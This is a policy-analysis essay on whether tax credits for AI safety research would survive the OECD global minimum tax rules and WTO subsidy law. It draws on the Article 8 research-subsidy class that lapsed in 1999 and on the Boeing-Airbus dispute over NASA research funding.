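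A refundable credit can still lead to a top-up tax if the country granting it doesn't tax the credit itself. A London laboratory that does research for its parent at cost plus a small margin might earn a profit of £10 million and receive a credit of £20 million. If Britain taxed only the profit, the laboratory would pay £2.5 million on a total of £30 million, or 8.3%, and would owe a top-up unless the group had other, more heavily taxed profits in Britain. Britain taxes the credit as well, so the laboratory pays £7.5 million, and its rate stays at 25% however large the credit is.

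### The January 2026 package

In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement by executive order, and his administration threatened to retaliate against countries that applied top-ups. The G7 governments agreed in June to exempt groups with an American parent from part of the tax, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). A group of 147 countries and jurisdictions approved the details on 5 January 2026. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) contains the full terms.

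#### Groups with an American parent

A group can choose to be exempt from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules if its parent is in a country with a suitable tax system. Among other things, the country must have a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a minimum tax of at least 15%, and a tax on its companies' foreign profits. RSM (2026) noted that only the United States qualified when the OECD announced the package.

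The exemption does not affect domestic top-up taxes. If Google's tax rate in Britain fell below 15%, Britain could still collect the difference, but France or Japan could not.

Foreign governments would therefore be unable to tax back a new US safety credit claimed by an American developer, although the United States' own minimum tax might limit the benefit. A British or Japanese group with a laboratory in San Francisco does not have this exemption. At the US rate of 21%, a group with $1 billion of American profit could use $60 million of non-refundable credits before its rate fell below 15%. With a 25% safety credit, it would reach that limit after spending $240 million on research, or sooner if it claimed other tax breaks.

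The United States could lose the exemption if Congress expanded tax breaks too far. A country keeps the exemption only while there is no material risk that its multinationals will pay less than 15% overall on their domestic profits. It must also tell the other members within three months if it materially expands a tax incentive. A safety credit would probably be too small to endanger the exemption, because the test applies to all of a country's multinationals together rather than individually.

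#### Incentives tied to local activity

The package also lets any large multinational, whatever its nationality, protect certain tax incentives from the top-up. When calculating the top-up, the multinational adds the value of the incentive back to the taxes it paid, up to a cap. To qualify, an incentive must depend on how much the company spends or on the volume of physical goods it produces. A low tax rate on all profits from patents does not qualify, because its value depends on income.

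The incentive must be available under general criteria, not at an official's discretion. It cannot reward spending made before it took effect, and the tax benefits for an item of spending cannot exceed its cost. Grants are outside the scheme, but this seldom matters because company accounts normally record them as income or lower costs.

The cap is normally the greater of 5.5% of the group's payroll in the country and 5.5% of the yearly depreciation of its tangible assets there. A group can instead choose a cap of 1% of the value of those assets, excluding land, but the choice lasts five years.

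The OECD illustrates the cap with a group that has a profit of 11,000, including 1,000 of refundable credits. It owes 1,500 in tax before credits, and 500 of non-refundable credits reduce this to 1,000, so its rate is 9.1%. The cap is 1,100. Adding the 500 back to its tax raises the rate to 13.6%. The group then uses the remaining 600 of the cap to remove 600 of refundable credits from its profit, which raises the rate to 14.4%. Before any payroll allowance, its top-up tax falls from 650 to 60.

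The table applies the safe harbour to the company with £1,000 million of profit. It assumes that payroll exceeds depreciation and again leaves out the payroll and asset allowance.

| Form of the £120 million credit | Tax counted | Profit counted | Effective rate | Top-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying refundable credit | £250 million | £1,120 million | 22.3% | None |
| Non-refundable, no safe harbour | £130 million | £1,000 million | 13.0% | £20 million |
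| Non-refundable, safe harbour, £100 million local payroll | £135.5 million | £1,000 million | 13.6% | £14.5 million |
| Non-refundable, safe harbour, £400 million local payroll | £152 million | £1,000 million | 15.2% | None |

Governments can also subsidise research with an extra deduction, which lets a company deduct more than it spent. In another OECD example, a company in a country with a 15% tax rate earns 1,000 in one year and 500 in the next. An extra deduction of 1,500 reduces its tax for both years to zero, a benefit of 225. Without the safe harbour, top-up taxes of 150 and 75 take back the whole benefit, but if the safe harbour applies and its cap is high enough, the company owes no top-up tax.

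Tax rules that only let companies deduct costs sooner, such as the immediate deduction for domestic research in US law, need no protection because the minimum tax already adjusts for differences in timing.

#### Putting the package into law

The new safe harbours apply to financial years starting in 2026 or later. Credits that companies used in 2024 and 2025 remain under the older rules, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* explains.

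Each country has to apply the package through its own law. In Britain, the Finance Bill that contains it passed its second reading in the House of Commons on 23 November 2026, and a committee has until 28 January 2027 to examine it. A Commons resolution of 3 November gives the exemption for American groups temporary legal force, according to OECD Pillars' *UK publishes draft legislation to implement the OECD's side-by-side Pillar Two package* (2026). The resolution does not cover the safe harbour for incentives, which still depends on the bill.

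KPMG's *Further details on the OECD Pillar Two side-by-side package* (2026) reports that the European Commission published a notice supporting the package on 12 January. Liechtenstein's government has proposed changes to its minimum tax law and attached the package to its bill.

The package may change again. Its members have promised to review its effects by 2029, including whether groups have moved their headquarters or profits to take advantage of it.

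### Which safety credit survives

The safest design is a credit that the state pays in cash within four years and taxes as income. This credit keeps its value even if the company has few local staff.

A company can keep a non-refundable safety credit, up to the cap, without another country taxing it back. The OECD does not restrict the kind of spending an incentive may support, so a credit for AI safety alone could qualify. European state aid law is stricter on this point and would probably treat the same credit as selective.

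Under the ban on discretion, officials can still check whether a project is safety research. They can approve it in advance as long as they apply published criteria and settle the amount after the company has spent the money, so a government could require companies to describe their projects beforehand. But if a panel picked the most promising projects and rejected others that met the criteria, the credit would probably lose its protection.

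Governments also cannot use the safe harbour just to refund the minimum tax. OECD members plan to monitor incentives and exclude any that mainly compensate companies for the tax.

#### Loss-making developers

Many AI start-ups are too small for the minimum tax to apply. A larger developer can exceed the €750 million revenue threshold while still losing money, but it generally owes no top-up tax in a country where it has no profit.

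A developer may face the top-up tax later if it has to carry forward non-refundable credits until it owes tax. Suppose it earns £40 million of these credits in each of three loss-making years, then becomes profitable and uses all £120 million at once. The safe harbour counts credits in the year the company uses them, so the full £120 million counts against one year's cap. A refundable credit avoids this build-up because the developer doesn't need to owe tax to benefit from it.

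### Why the cap works as a location rule

For a company below the 15% minimum, each extra £1 million of local payroll raises the cap by £55,000 and can reduce the top-up by the same amount. In the £1,000 million example, a payroll of about £364 million is enough to remove the top-up. Hiring the same people abroad does not raise the cap in the country that pays the credit.

This cap is harder to avoid through paperwork alone than some existing location rules. A British company can increase its UK research claim by directly employing a team in California, but that would not raise the British cap, which counts people who work for the group in Britain. Owning a data centre in Britain could raise the cap through depreciation, but buying cloud computing as a service probably would not.

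The cap treats sales staff and safety researchers alike, because the OECD chose a measure that spares tax authorities from judging each incentive separately. This favours groups that already have a large local business. If a laboratory's only cost is £20 million of salaries, a 25% credit is worth £5 million but the cap is £1.1 million. If its group has another £80 million of local payroll, the cap rises to £5.5 million and could protect the whole credit.

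Britain's version adds a more direct location rule. Under the UK government's *Pillar Two draft legislation*, published in July, an incentive based on spending qualifies only if the company incurs the expenditure "in the territory". Its explanatory note, *Clause 1* (2026), says this means the territory that gives the incentive.

After the Fournier ruling, a member state of the European Union must open its research credit to work in other member states, but a British tax calculation might not protect the part of a non-refundable credit that pays for work in Lisbon. The state could avoid the problem by making the credit refundable, because a qualifying refundable credit counts as income wherever the research takes place.

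### Less competition, or competition in cash

Supporters see the tax as a limit on how far countries can undercut one another's tax rates. When the G7 reached its deal in 2025, the head of the OECD (2025) said the deal could fulfil the original aim of "multilaterally agreed limitations on corporate tax competition". On this view, the safe harbour allows subsidies tied to real work but still discourages companies from moving profits on paper. Bloomberg Tax's *New OECD Rules Impact Tax Incentive Design for Global Businesses* (2026) likewise describes the safe harbour as a return to the campaign's original purpose of preventing profit shifting without deterring genuine investment.

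A less favourable reading is that the rules shift competition towards subsidies that richer states can afford more easily. A low tax rate or a tax holiday needs no payment from the treasury, but it lowers the effective rate and can trigger a top-up. A refundable credit can attract the same companies with less risk of a top-up, but only if the government can pay those that owe no tax. The safe harbour gives poorer states another option, but it helps little where multinationals have few staff or assets.

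The American exemption weakens the claim that the tax limits competition. The FACT Coalition's *Under U.S. Pressure, OECD Agrees to Deal Allowing Continued Tax Abuse* calls the exemption a "regrettable setback" for the fight against corporate tax avoidance. In a country without a domestic top-up tax, an American group can now keep a tax break that a Japanese competitor might lose. Such a country could attract American laboratories with a low tax rate, as it could before the minimum tax.

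The preference for credits based on spending mostly suits AI safety research. Much of this research never produces a profit of its own, so a low tax rate would do little to encourage it. But a government that cannot afford to pay loss-making developers in cash will find it hard to attract them with a credit, and may do better to spend a smaller, fixed sum on grants.

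## The WTO's protected class of research subsidies and its end in 1999

Even if a subsidy keeps its value under the minimum tax, another country may complain under trade law that the subsidy harms its companies. From 1995 to 1999, the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) protected many research subsidies from such complaints. A 25% credit for AI safety research would have been well below the ceilings for protected subsidies. WTO members then failed to renew the protection, so a government that subsidises research in one industry now runs some risk of a challenge.

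### What counts as a subsidy

Under the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (SCM Agreement), a subsidy is a financial contribution by a government or public body that benefits someone. Grants, cheap loans and tax that a government chooses not to collect all count as contributions. The agreement gives tax credits as an example of uncollected tax, so a US tax credit for AI safety research would clearly be a subsidy.

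Other members can act against a subsidy only if it is "specific", meaning it goes to certain companies or industries. Grossman and Sykes (2025), in *International Discipline of Government Subsidies*, describe specificity as a test of industrial targeting. Public education and motorways also help companies, but in too many industries to count as specific.

The agreement originally had three classes of subsidy. The International Trade Administration's *WTO Statement of Administrative Action (Subsidies and Countervailing Measures)*, the US government's 1994 explanation of the deal, gives them the colours of traffic lights:

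- **Prohibited (red):** subsidies that depend on exporting, or on using domestic instead of imported goods. A complainant doesn't have to prove any harm.
- **Actionable (yellow):** other specific subsidies. They are lawful, but another member can act if they harm its interests, for example by taking sales from its companies.
- **Non-actionable (green):** subsidies that were safe from challenge. Besides subsidies that are not specific, this class covered some aid for research, for disadvantaged regions and for adapting existing plants to new environmental laws.

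A member harmed by an actionable subsidy can bring a case at the WTO. If subsidised imports are injuring its domestic industry, it can instead charge a countervailing duty, an extra import tax that cancels out the subsidy.

The agreement covers only goods. Cars and robots are goods, but access to a chatbot over the internet looks more like a service, and WTO members have never agreed on similar subsidy rules for services. A safety credit would therefore be easiest to challenge where the research improves a physical product, such as a self-driving car.

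### Would a credit for AI safety alone be specific?

A subsidy is specific in law if the legislation explicitly limits it to certain companies or industries. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation limits the type of research but not the type of company, so companies in any industry could claim. That is a reasonable defence, but it is secure only if companies qualify automatically under neutral criteria that are "economic in nature and horizontal in application", which the agreement illustrates with number of employees and company size. The plan's list of eight AI research topics is much narrower than those examples.

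Even if the credit is not specific in law, it may be specific in fact. A complainant can point to a small number of users, to a few companies that dominate the scheme or receive disproportionately large amounts, or to the way officials use their discretion. For example, 300 companies might claim a total of $1 billion, with $700 million going to four AI developers. The government could reply that those four do 70% of the country's AI safety research, so their share of the credit is in proportion. The complainant would compare that share with the four developers' much smaller share of the economy. The text leaves open which comparison is right.

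A WTO panel would also have to consider how diverse the economy is and how long the scheme has been running. In a country with as many industries as the United States, such concentration is harder to explain. But in the scheme's first year or two, the government could argue that other companies had not yet had time to apply.

A credit for AI safety alone is probably specific in fact, and the case for that finding grows stronger as the largest developers claim more of it. A grant programme would be even more likely to be found specific, because a panel looks at how often officials approve and refuse applications.

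A government could avoid the problem by raising its credit for all research, because many industries use that credit. But if safety made up 1% of qualifying research, the treasury would spend $100 for every $1 that went to safety research. Accepting some risk of a trade dispute would cost most governments less.

### What Article 8 protected

Article 8 protected certain research subsidies even though they were specific. It covered research by companies, and by universities and research institutes working under contract with companies. Public money could pay for no more than a set share of a project's eligible costs over its lifetime:

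- 75% for industrial research, the search for new knowledge that could lead to new or significantly better products, processes or services;
- 50% for pre-competitive development, which turns such findings into a plan, a design or a first prototype that is not fit for commercial use;
- 62.5%, the average of the two, for programmes that include both.

These ceilings were higher than the European Union's current basic rates for similar work.

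The average applied regardless of the mix, so adding a little industrial research to a development project raised the ceiling on aid. On a $40 million programme with $36 million of development and $4 million of industrial research, the average allowed $25 million of aid, whereas separate ceilings would have allowed $21 million.

Subsidies were protected only up to the first non-commercial prototype. Pilot projects qualified only if the company could not put them to commercial use, and routine changes to existing products never qualified, even if they improved the products. Article 8's research rules also excluded civil aircraft, because negotiators expected to write separate rules for that industry. So Boeing and Airbus, whose governments later fought the best-known dispute over research subsidies, could not have relied on Article 8's research rules.

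The agreement did not apply at all to fundamental research that universities and research institutes carried out independently. This exclusion is in a footnote to Article 8, so a lawyer might argue that it expired with the article. This would seldom matter, because a university that publishes its findings rarely gives one company an advantage that a foreign competitor could complain about.

#### Notification and the remaining remedy

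A government that wanted formal protection had to notify the WTO's subsidies committee of a programme before starting it, and then report on it every year. Other members could ask about individual awards, but governments did not have to disclose confidential business information. If a member disputed the committee's decision, or the committee failed to make one, the matter went to binding arbitration, which had to finish within 120 days.

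A government that had not notified a programme in advance could still defend the subsidy against another member's challenge by showing that it met the conditions of Article 8. Advance notification mainly gave governments certainty.

Under Article 9, a member could object even to a subsidy that met every condition if the programme seriously harmed one of its industries and the damage would be difficult to repair. This was a higher standard than for ordinary actionable subsidies. The two governments had 60 days to reach a settlement, after which the committee had 120 days to examine the evidence. If the committee found such harm, it could recommend changes, and the subsidising government had six months to make them. If it did not, the other member could then retaliate, about a year after it first complained and only in proportion to the harm.

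### Testing the 25% credit

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's example, a fictional company spends $40 million on safety research and receives a $10 million credit. The table assumes that all $40 million is eligible.

| Type of work | Ceiling | Most aid allowed | Room left after the $10 million credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial research | 75% | $30 million | $20 million |
| Both types in one programme | 62.5% | $25 million | $15 million |
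| Pre-competitive development | 50% | $20 million | $10 million |

A government could have doubled the credit and still stayed within every ceiling. The harder condition was that the aid could pay only for five kinds of cost:

- researchers, technicians and support staff who worked exclusively on the research;
- instruments, equipment, land and buildings used exclusively and permanently for it;
- consultancy and similar services used exclusively for it, including bought-in research and patents;
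- extra overheads that resulted directly from it;
- other running costs that resulted directly from it, such as materials.

The word "exclusively" would have been a problem for AI companies. An engineer who spends three days a week on safety and two on a product does not work exclusively on the research, so the rule, read strictly, excluded the engineer's whole salary. The existing US research credit can generally cover the qualifying part. A safety credit would have been sure of protection only if it defined staff costs more strictly than American companies are used to, or if companies set up separate safety teams.

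#### Rented computing

Article 8 does not mention rented computing. A company could hardly have claimed rented servers as equipment, since it does not use them permanently. But the cost of renting them for a safety experiment is a running cost that results directly from the research, so it probably would have qualified.

A company that owned its chips would have had more difficulty than one that rented them. A cluster that runs safety experiments at night and serves customers by day is not used exclusively for research. The company might have claimed the electricity for the experiments as a running cost, but not the chips. The US research credit also favours renting, though for a different reason.

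#### Evaluating a model already on sale

Suppose a company invents a test that shows whether a model is hiding its abilities, and tries it out on a chatbot it already sells. The work still fits the definition of industrial research, because it seeks new knowledge that could significantly improve an existing product.

Running the same test before every new release would not have qualified for protection under Article 8, because it is closer to quality control and produces knowledge about one product but no new method. The British credit also does little for repeated testing.

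A new safety training method is the hardest case. An aircraft or drug company usually needs years of work to turn a prototype into a product, but an AI developer may test a method on a copy of its commercial model and, if it works, release that copy within weeks. The copy could then count as a prototype fit for commercial use, which was beyond the limit. A company could have stayed within the limit by testing the method on a small research model, but the results might not have held for the commercial model.

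### Why the class lapsed

Under Article 31, the protected class was to last five years, until 31 December 1999. The subsidies committee had to review it beforehand and could extend it, with or without changes, but only by consensus. A single member could therefore end the protection by blocking an extension.

*Subsidies Used by North to Lapse End 1999?* (Raghavan, 1999) reports on the committee's meeting of 1 November. Canada, the European Community, South Korea, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Hong Kong wanted an extension. India, Brazil, Thailand, the Philippines and New Zealand opposed one. The United States said it could support an extension if there was a consensus, but there wasn't.

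India argued that the protected class had benefited only developed countries. The Dominican Republic called Article 8 "among the most flagrant examples of imbalance in the WTO Agreements", according to committee minutes cited in Asmelash (2022), *The First Ten Years of WTO Jurisprudence on Renewable Energy Support Measures*. The rules protected the large research programmes that rich countries could afford, but banned subsidies that rewarded exports or the use of local parts, which poorer countries relied on more. New Zealand was also opposed, so the split was not purely between rich and poor.

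India and its allies had offered to renew the protection if ministers also protected developing countries' export and local-content subsidies. The United States and other industrialised countries refused, arguing that this would upset the balance of the original deal. Without that concession, developing countries had little reason to renew protection for other countries' subsidies.

The ministerial conference in Seattle ended on 3 December without agreement. According to a report reproduced by GRAIN, a non-profit group, members at the General Council meeting on 17 December deferred the expiring provisions to consultations in the new year and promised to show restraint in the meantime. The consultations did not lead members to renew Article 8.

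Governments may not have felt they were losing much. There seems to be no clear record that any of them notified a research programme under Article 8 in those five years. They could claim its protection later without notifying, and notifying was risky. Grossman and Sykes, writing about the agreement's general duty to report subsidies, call the official notification of a specific subsidy "an engraved invitation to legal challenges". A government that notified a programme under Article 8 faced a similar risk if the committee found that the programme failed the test.

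### What changed on 1 January 2000

Research subsidies remained legal after 1999, but specific ones moved from the protected class to the actionable one, so another member can challenge them if it can prove harm. A 25% credit for AI safety remains lawful unless it depends on exports or on the use of domestic goods.

The end of Article 8's protection in 1999 changed nothing for subsidies that are not specific. Article 8 listed them as protected, but a separate rule in Article 1, still in force, already puts them beyond challenge. The general research credits in Britain and the United States have probably never depended on Article 8.

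A government that pays a specific subsidy can no longer end a case by showing that the subsidy covered less than 75% or 50% of the costs. A complainant now has to show only ordinary harm, not damage that would be difficult to repair. In the Boeing dispute, the WTO later found that research subsidies had caused such ordinary harm.

But a rule that helped complainants expired on the same day. Under Article 6.1, subsidies above 5% of a product's value were presumed to cause serious prejudice to other members' trade unless the subsidising government proved otherwise. Suppose a company received a $10 million subsidy that did not meet the conditions of Article 8, to develop a robot with $100 million of sales. In 1999 the company's government would have had to show that the subsidy did no harm, whereas today the complainant has to show that it did. The expiry of the two rules therefore made modest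 research subsidies easier to challenge and some very large ones harder.

### Attempts to bring it back

In Doha in November 2001, ministers launched a new round of trade talks and took note of a proposal to protect developing countries' subsidies for goals such as technology research. They urged members to show restraint in challenging such subsidies during the talks. The round produced no new protected class. Later suggestions for reviving Article 8 came mostly from scholars who wanted more room for green subsidies, and Asmelash found that WTO members had not seriously considered any of them by 2022.

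The strongest pressure now comes from the African Group, which has made a series of proposals on industrial policy since March 2023. In a paper of October 2025, quoted in Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026), the group complains that the end of Article 8 "stifles this ambition to industrialise". It also considers the old ceilings "too conservative for the climate change response necessary to decarbonise", so it may want higher ones. Naidu, who works for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, calls this the most precise proposal by developing countries.

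Developing countries led the opposition to Article 8 in 1999. The African Group now wants research subsidies protected, but as part of a wider change that would give poorer countries more freedom to support their industries. The South Centre (2025) lists both local content and research support among the flexibilities the group hopes to restore. According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, India, China and Indonesia have strongly supported the group's broader proposal on industrial policy. India's support is consistent with its position in 1999, when it objected to a list that protected only rich countries' subsidies.

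The African Group submitted another reform paper in March 2026, shortly before the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. In *MC14 in Yaoundé*, Naidu (2026) compares members' positions before the conference. The European Union, Britain and the United States mainly wanted tighter rules on subsidies that distort trade. China was open to updating the SCM Agreement if countries kept enough freedom to develop their industries. The European Union also proposed better treatment for subsidies that governments report than for those they don't, which was part of the idea behind Article 8.

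The conference left these disagreements for later talks. On 26 June the chair of the General Council opened a new phase, with separate discussions on decision-making, development, fair competition and the WTO's basic principles. In July, reviving Article 8 was still a proposal. Any change to the agreement is likely to need a consensus, and Asmelash thinks the divide that prevented one in 1999 has grown since then.

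A waiver might be quicker than a new treaty text. Members can suspend a rule in exceptional circumstances. Asmelash considers this option for renewable energy, and a government could likewise argue for a waiver to prevent an AI catastrophe. Both would face the same obstacle, because members had adopted every earlier waiver by consensus, even though the formal requirement is a three-quarters majority.

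### Useful research or disguised industrial aid?

Grossman and Sykes support a new protected class of research subsidies because a rule that discourages governments from funding research can also hurt other countries. This argument is especially strong for AI safety, since a country could lose more by stopping foreign safety research than its companies would gain.

Grossman and Sykes worry mainly about enforcement. A government might claim protection for a subsidy that does not deserve it and disclose too little for anyone to check. Challenging the claim would be expensive, and each of the other members would hope that another would do it. They suggest central oversight through the WTO's regular reviews of each member's trade policy. They would also require a government to show that no less trade-distorting subsidy was reasonably available. Reporting would have to improve a great deal first.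 In September 2025, 113 members had still not submitted that year's subsidy notifications, according to the British paper that Naidu summarises.

AI safety would be a hard case for such a system because safety work and product development overlap. Suppose half of a $40 million safety project is product development. Under the old 75% ceiling for industrial research, the government could pay $15 million towards the product work with the protection of WTO law. With a 25% ceiling, it could pay $5 million. The old ceilings limited disguised aid but were too high to prevent it.

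A duty to publish would help more than a lower ceiling. A foreign competitor has much less reason to complain if it can use the results, and publication also helps outsiders judge whether the work was about safety. The original Article 8 had no such condition. Dangerous findings would need an exception, and a government that kept them secret could reasonably accept a lower ceiling in return.

The practical value of a revived class would depend partly on how well the WTO settles disputes. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for years, so a government that loses a case can appeal to a body that cannot hear it. Naidu counts more than thirty rulings that have ended this way. Countervailing duties do not depend on a WTO ruling, so protection from them would now matter more to a company exporting goods than protection from WTO cases.

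A small group of countries might get most of the benefit without waiting for the whole WTO to agree. The United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, for example, could promise not to challenge one another's subsidies for published AI safety research. They would also need to change their domestic laws, because companies, not governments, usually start countervailing-duty cases. The promise would not bind China or others outside the group, but it would cover many of the countries most likely to pay for the research.

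## What happens when a research subsidy is challenged: NASA, Boeing and Airbus

The WTO's protection for research subsidies lapsed at the end of 1999. The biggest test of the remaining rules since then has been a dispute over passenger jets. In 2005 the United States filed a complaint about European support for Airbus, and the European side filed one about US support for Boeing. Part of the European complaint concerned Boeing's research with NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, and with the Department of Defense. In 2012 the WTO upheld a finding that research subsidies had given Boeing's 787 a head start, causing Airbus to lose sales and holding down its prices.

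On that reasoning, a government risks a challenge whenever its research money helps a company bring out a better product. A subsidy for AI safety research is probably less open to challenge than NASA's contracts were, because companies sell most AI as a service and can publish what they learn about safety.

### When a research contract is a subsidy

WTO judges found that Boeing received at least $5.3 billion in unlawful aid between 1989 and 2006, according to Treasury & Risk's *WTO U.S. Aid to Boeing Illegal* (2012). The European Union had claimed $19.1 billion. NASA's research programmes accounted for $2.6 billion of the $5.3 billion, or about $144 million a year. Another $2.2 billion came from tax breaks for exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WTO panel says Boeing received banned U.S. subsidies* (2011).

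Hillman and Reynolds (2020), in *Article 21.5 DSU Appellate Body Report United States*, describe three kinds of research contract. NASA paid Boeing and let it use government facilities and staff. The Defense Department shared the cost of some research with Boeing under agreements called assistance instruments. The department also bought research for its own weapons systems through ordinary procurement contracts. Boeing kept the patents under all three, and the government received a free licence to use them for its own purposes. The Defense Department had unlimited rights to the data from its procurement contracts, but Boeing could keep the data from assistance instruments private for an agreed period.

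The United States argued that it had only bought research services. This was a serious defence, because the SCM Agreement lists government purchases of goods among the payments that can be subsidies, but not purchases of services. The WTO panel that first heard the case asked who mainly benefited from each contract. It decided that the NASA contracts and assistance instruments mainly served Boeing and were subsidies, while the procurement contracts mainly served the government and were not.

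The appeal judges rejected that test. They compared the NASA contracts and assistance instruments to government investments in joint ventures, so they still counted the money as a subsidy. They did not decide whether the procurement contracts were subsidies too.

Neven and Sykes (2014), in *United States*, think the issue was whether Boeing received more in total than its work was worth, and that both approaches missed this. The appeal judges relied heavily on who owned the patents, but a company that expects to keep valuable patents may accept less cash, especially if it has to compete for the contract. Neven and Sykes do agree with the European side that excluding all purchases of services from the subsidy rules would leave a large loophole, because a government could then pay a favoured company far more than a service is worth, such as $100 million a day for rubbish collection.

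A government could not defend a tax credit for AI safety research this way, because it would not be buying anything, but it might be able to defend a contract. If a ministry holds a competitive tender for tests of dangerous AI abilities, pays the market price and publishes the results, it can reasonably say that it bought a service. If it instead pays a developer's costs and lets the developer keep the patents and data, the arrangement looks more like NASA's.

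### From a NASA programme to a lost sale

The European side also had to prove harm, in this case serious prejudice. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), this includes lost sales, suppressed prices and displaced exports of a "like product". A complainant usually argues that the subsidy let a company charge less, but for the research money the judges accepted a different argument, known as technology effects.

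The WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2019), a later ruling in the same dispute, again describes how the research programmes worked. NASA and the Defense Department had concentrated on technologies with the greatest commercial promise, such as those that lower an airline's operating costs. NASA rates a technology's maturity from 1, when its basic principles have been observed, to 9, when it is in use. The programmes brought risky technologies up to level 6, at which engineers can demonstrate a prototype. Boeing had little incentive to pay for such early work alone.

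After that work, Boeing launched the 787 in April 2004 and promised the first deliveries for 2008. The panel thought that without the subsidies, Boeing would likely have launched either the same aircraft significantly later or a less advanced one in 2004. It did not decide which, because in either case Airbus would have faced weaker competition for orders of jets with 200 to 300 seats. It concluded that the subsidies had caused Airbus significant lost sales and lower prices, and threatened its exports. The finding about exports was upheld on appeal only for Australia.

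The judges found that the subsidies had saved Boeing time in developing the 787, though they did not say that NASA had invented it. In 2012 the appeal judges held that the exact amount of time "was not critical".

### Why a small subsidy can cause a large legal harm

When a complaint is about prices, the size of the subsidy limits how much harm it can explain. If a tax break is worth $1 million per aircraft and the rival's offer was $10 million more expensive, the tax break can hardly explain the airline's choice. But the harm from a head start can be much larger than the subsidy that made it possible. If a $10 million research subsidy lets a company launch a robot a year early and win a $300 million order from a competitor, the legal harm is the loss of the whole order.

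A research subsidy can also cause harm through later products. The European Union argued that the research behind the 787 had helped Boeing develop newer versions of that aircraft, the 777X and the 737 MAX. In the case against Airbus, WTO judges accepted in 2018 that government loans for earlier aircraft had led to innovations that improved later models and contributed to Boeing's losses. If a losing government does not comply, the WTO bases the permitted retaliation on the harm, so it can exceed the original subsidy.

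Kennedy (2019), in *The Adverse Effects of Technological Innovation under WTO Subsidy Rules*, warns that this reasoning leaves research subsidies particularly vulnerable to challenge and may be too broad for the agreement. A narrower test would count only the effects on a company's costs and prices. Under that test, NASA's money would have mattered if it let Boeing sell the 787 for less, but not if it only made the aircraft better or available sooner. Japan and South Korea, third parties in the case, had reason to worry about a broad test because both governments fund a great deal of industrial research.

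But a rival loses the order whether the airline chooses a better aircraft at the same price or a cheaper one. If only prices counted, a government could pay to develop a product that beat all its competitors, as long as the company did not sell it at a discount. The agreement's test is the effect of a subsidy, and it does not restrict how that effect comes about. The wider reading therefore seems right in principle. The weakness of the 2012 ruling was that the judges required so little evidence of what would have happened without the subsidies.

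#### Would Airbus have done the same thing?

Neven and Sykes point out that Boeing might have done the research without the subsidies, in which case the money merely enriched its shareholders. They would have compared each project's expected return with and without the subsidies, as the European Commission does for large cases of state aid.

To justify a safety research subsidy at home, a government needs evidence that companies did research they would not otherwise have done. A foreign complainant could use the same evidence to show that the subsidy changed the market.

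The judges also assumed that Airbus would have developed the same aircraft whatever Boeing did. But if the 787 had come later, Airbus might have kept improving its older A330 and delayed the A350, its competitor to the 787. Neven and Sykes illustrate this with invented payoffs for launching early or late, where a subsidy adds 1.5 to Boeing's payoff from launching early.

| Boeing launches | Airbus launches | Boeing's payoff without subsidy | Boeing's payoff with subsidy | Airbus's payoff |
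|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Early | Late | 4 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Late | Early | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Late | Late | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Without the subsidy, both companies launch late and each gets 5. With it, Boeing does better by launching early whatever Airbus does, and Airbus's best response is to launch early too. Airbus then gets 3.5, which is 1.5 less than it would get without the subsidy. The WTO's method gives a loss of only 0.5, because it compares 3.5 with the 4 that Airbus would get if it launched early and Boeing launched late.

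In this example the WTO's method understates the harm, but it can also find harm where there is none. If Airbus's payoff when both launch early were 5.5 instead of 3.5, the subsidy would leave Airbus better off than before, even though it might still lose some orders to the 787. Neven and Sykes do not claim either set of numbers is realistic.

Competing AI developers also watch one another's release dates. If a subsidised company releases a safer model early, a competitor may release its own sooner and gain customers it would not otherwise have had. To prove harm, a complainant should have to show what both companies would have done without the subsidy.

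### Seven years of compliance proceedings

The United States had until September 2012 to withdraw the subsidies or remove their harmful effects. It changed the terms of the old research contracts through new patent licences with Boeing and said it had complied. The European Union disagreed, and the case went back to a panel.

The panel decided in 2017 that the licences did not withdraw the subsidies. It then had to establish whether Boeing's head start was still harming Airbus after September 2012, so the length of the head start, which had not been critical in the original case, became critical. Boeing's engineers estimated that the company could have done the research without the subsidies in time to launch the 787 by April 2006. They said, for instance, that replicating NASA's work on composite aircraft structures would have taken less than two years. The panel accepted only that Boeing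 would have launched the aircraft "at least several years" before September 2012, and concluded that the head start was over.

In 2019 the WTO Appellate Body overturned that conclusion because the panel had looked only at the launch date. Airlines order jets years ahead and pay most of the price on delivery, and many had chosen Boeing because it could deliver sooner. A head start could therefore still affect sales when the aircraft arrived. The table gives the dates that the two sides and the judges discussed. Its third row shows 2010, the latest launch date that seemed consistent with the panel's finding, plus the usual delays.

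| Scenario | 787 launch | Promised first delivery | Actual first delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, with subsidies | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 |
| No subsidies, US estimate | 2006 | 2010 | 2013 |
| No subsidies, latest date on the panel's finding | 2010 | 2014 | 2017 |
| No subsidies, EU estimate | Up to 2012 | Up to 2016 | Up to 2019 |

The first promised delivery without subsidies would have fallen before September 2012 in some rows and after it in others. The appeal judges could not gather new evidence to settle the dates, and WTO rules did not let them send the case back to the panel, so they made no finding on whether the research subsidies were still harming Airbus. They also lacked the evidence to decide whether the Defense Department's procurement contracts were subsidies.

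According to Hillman and Reynolds, WTO rules require a compliance ruling within 90 days where possible, but the panel took 1,702 days and the appeal another 637. They call the case a failure of the WTO's dispute settlement system.

The US Trade Representative's *In Major Win for the United States* (2017) announced that the panel had found 28 of 29 challenged programmes consistent with WTO rules. But the panel had found that NASA's payments were still subsidies, and had cleared them only for lack of proof of continuing harm. The appeal left the matter undecided.

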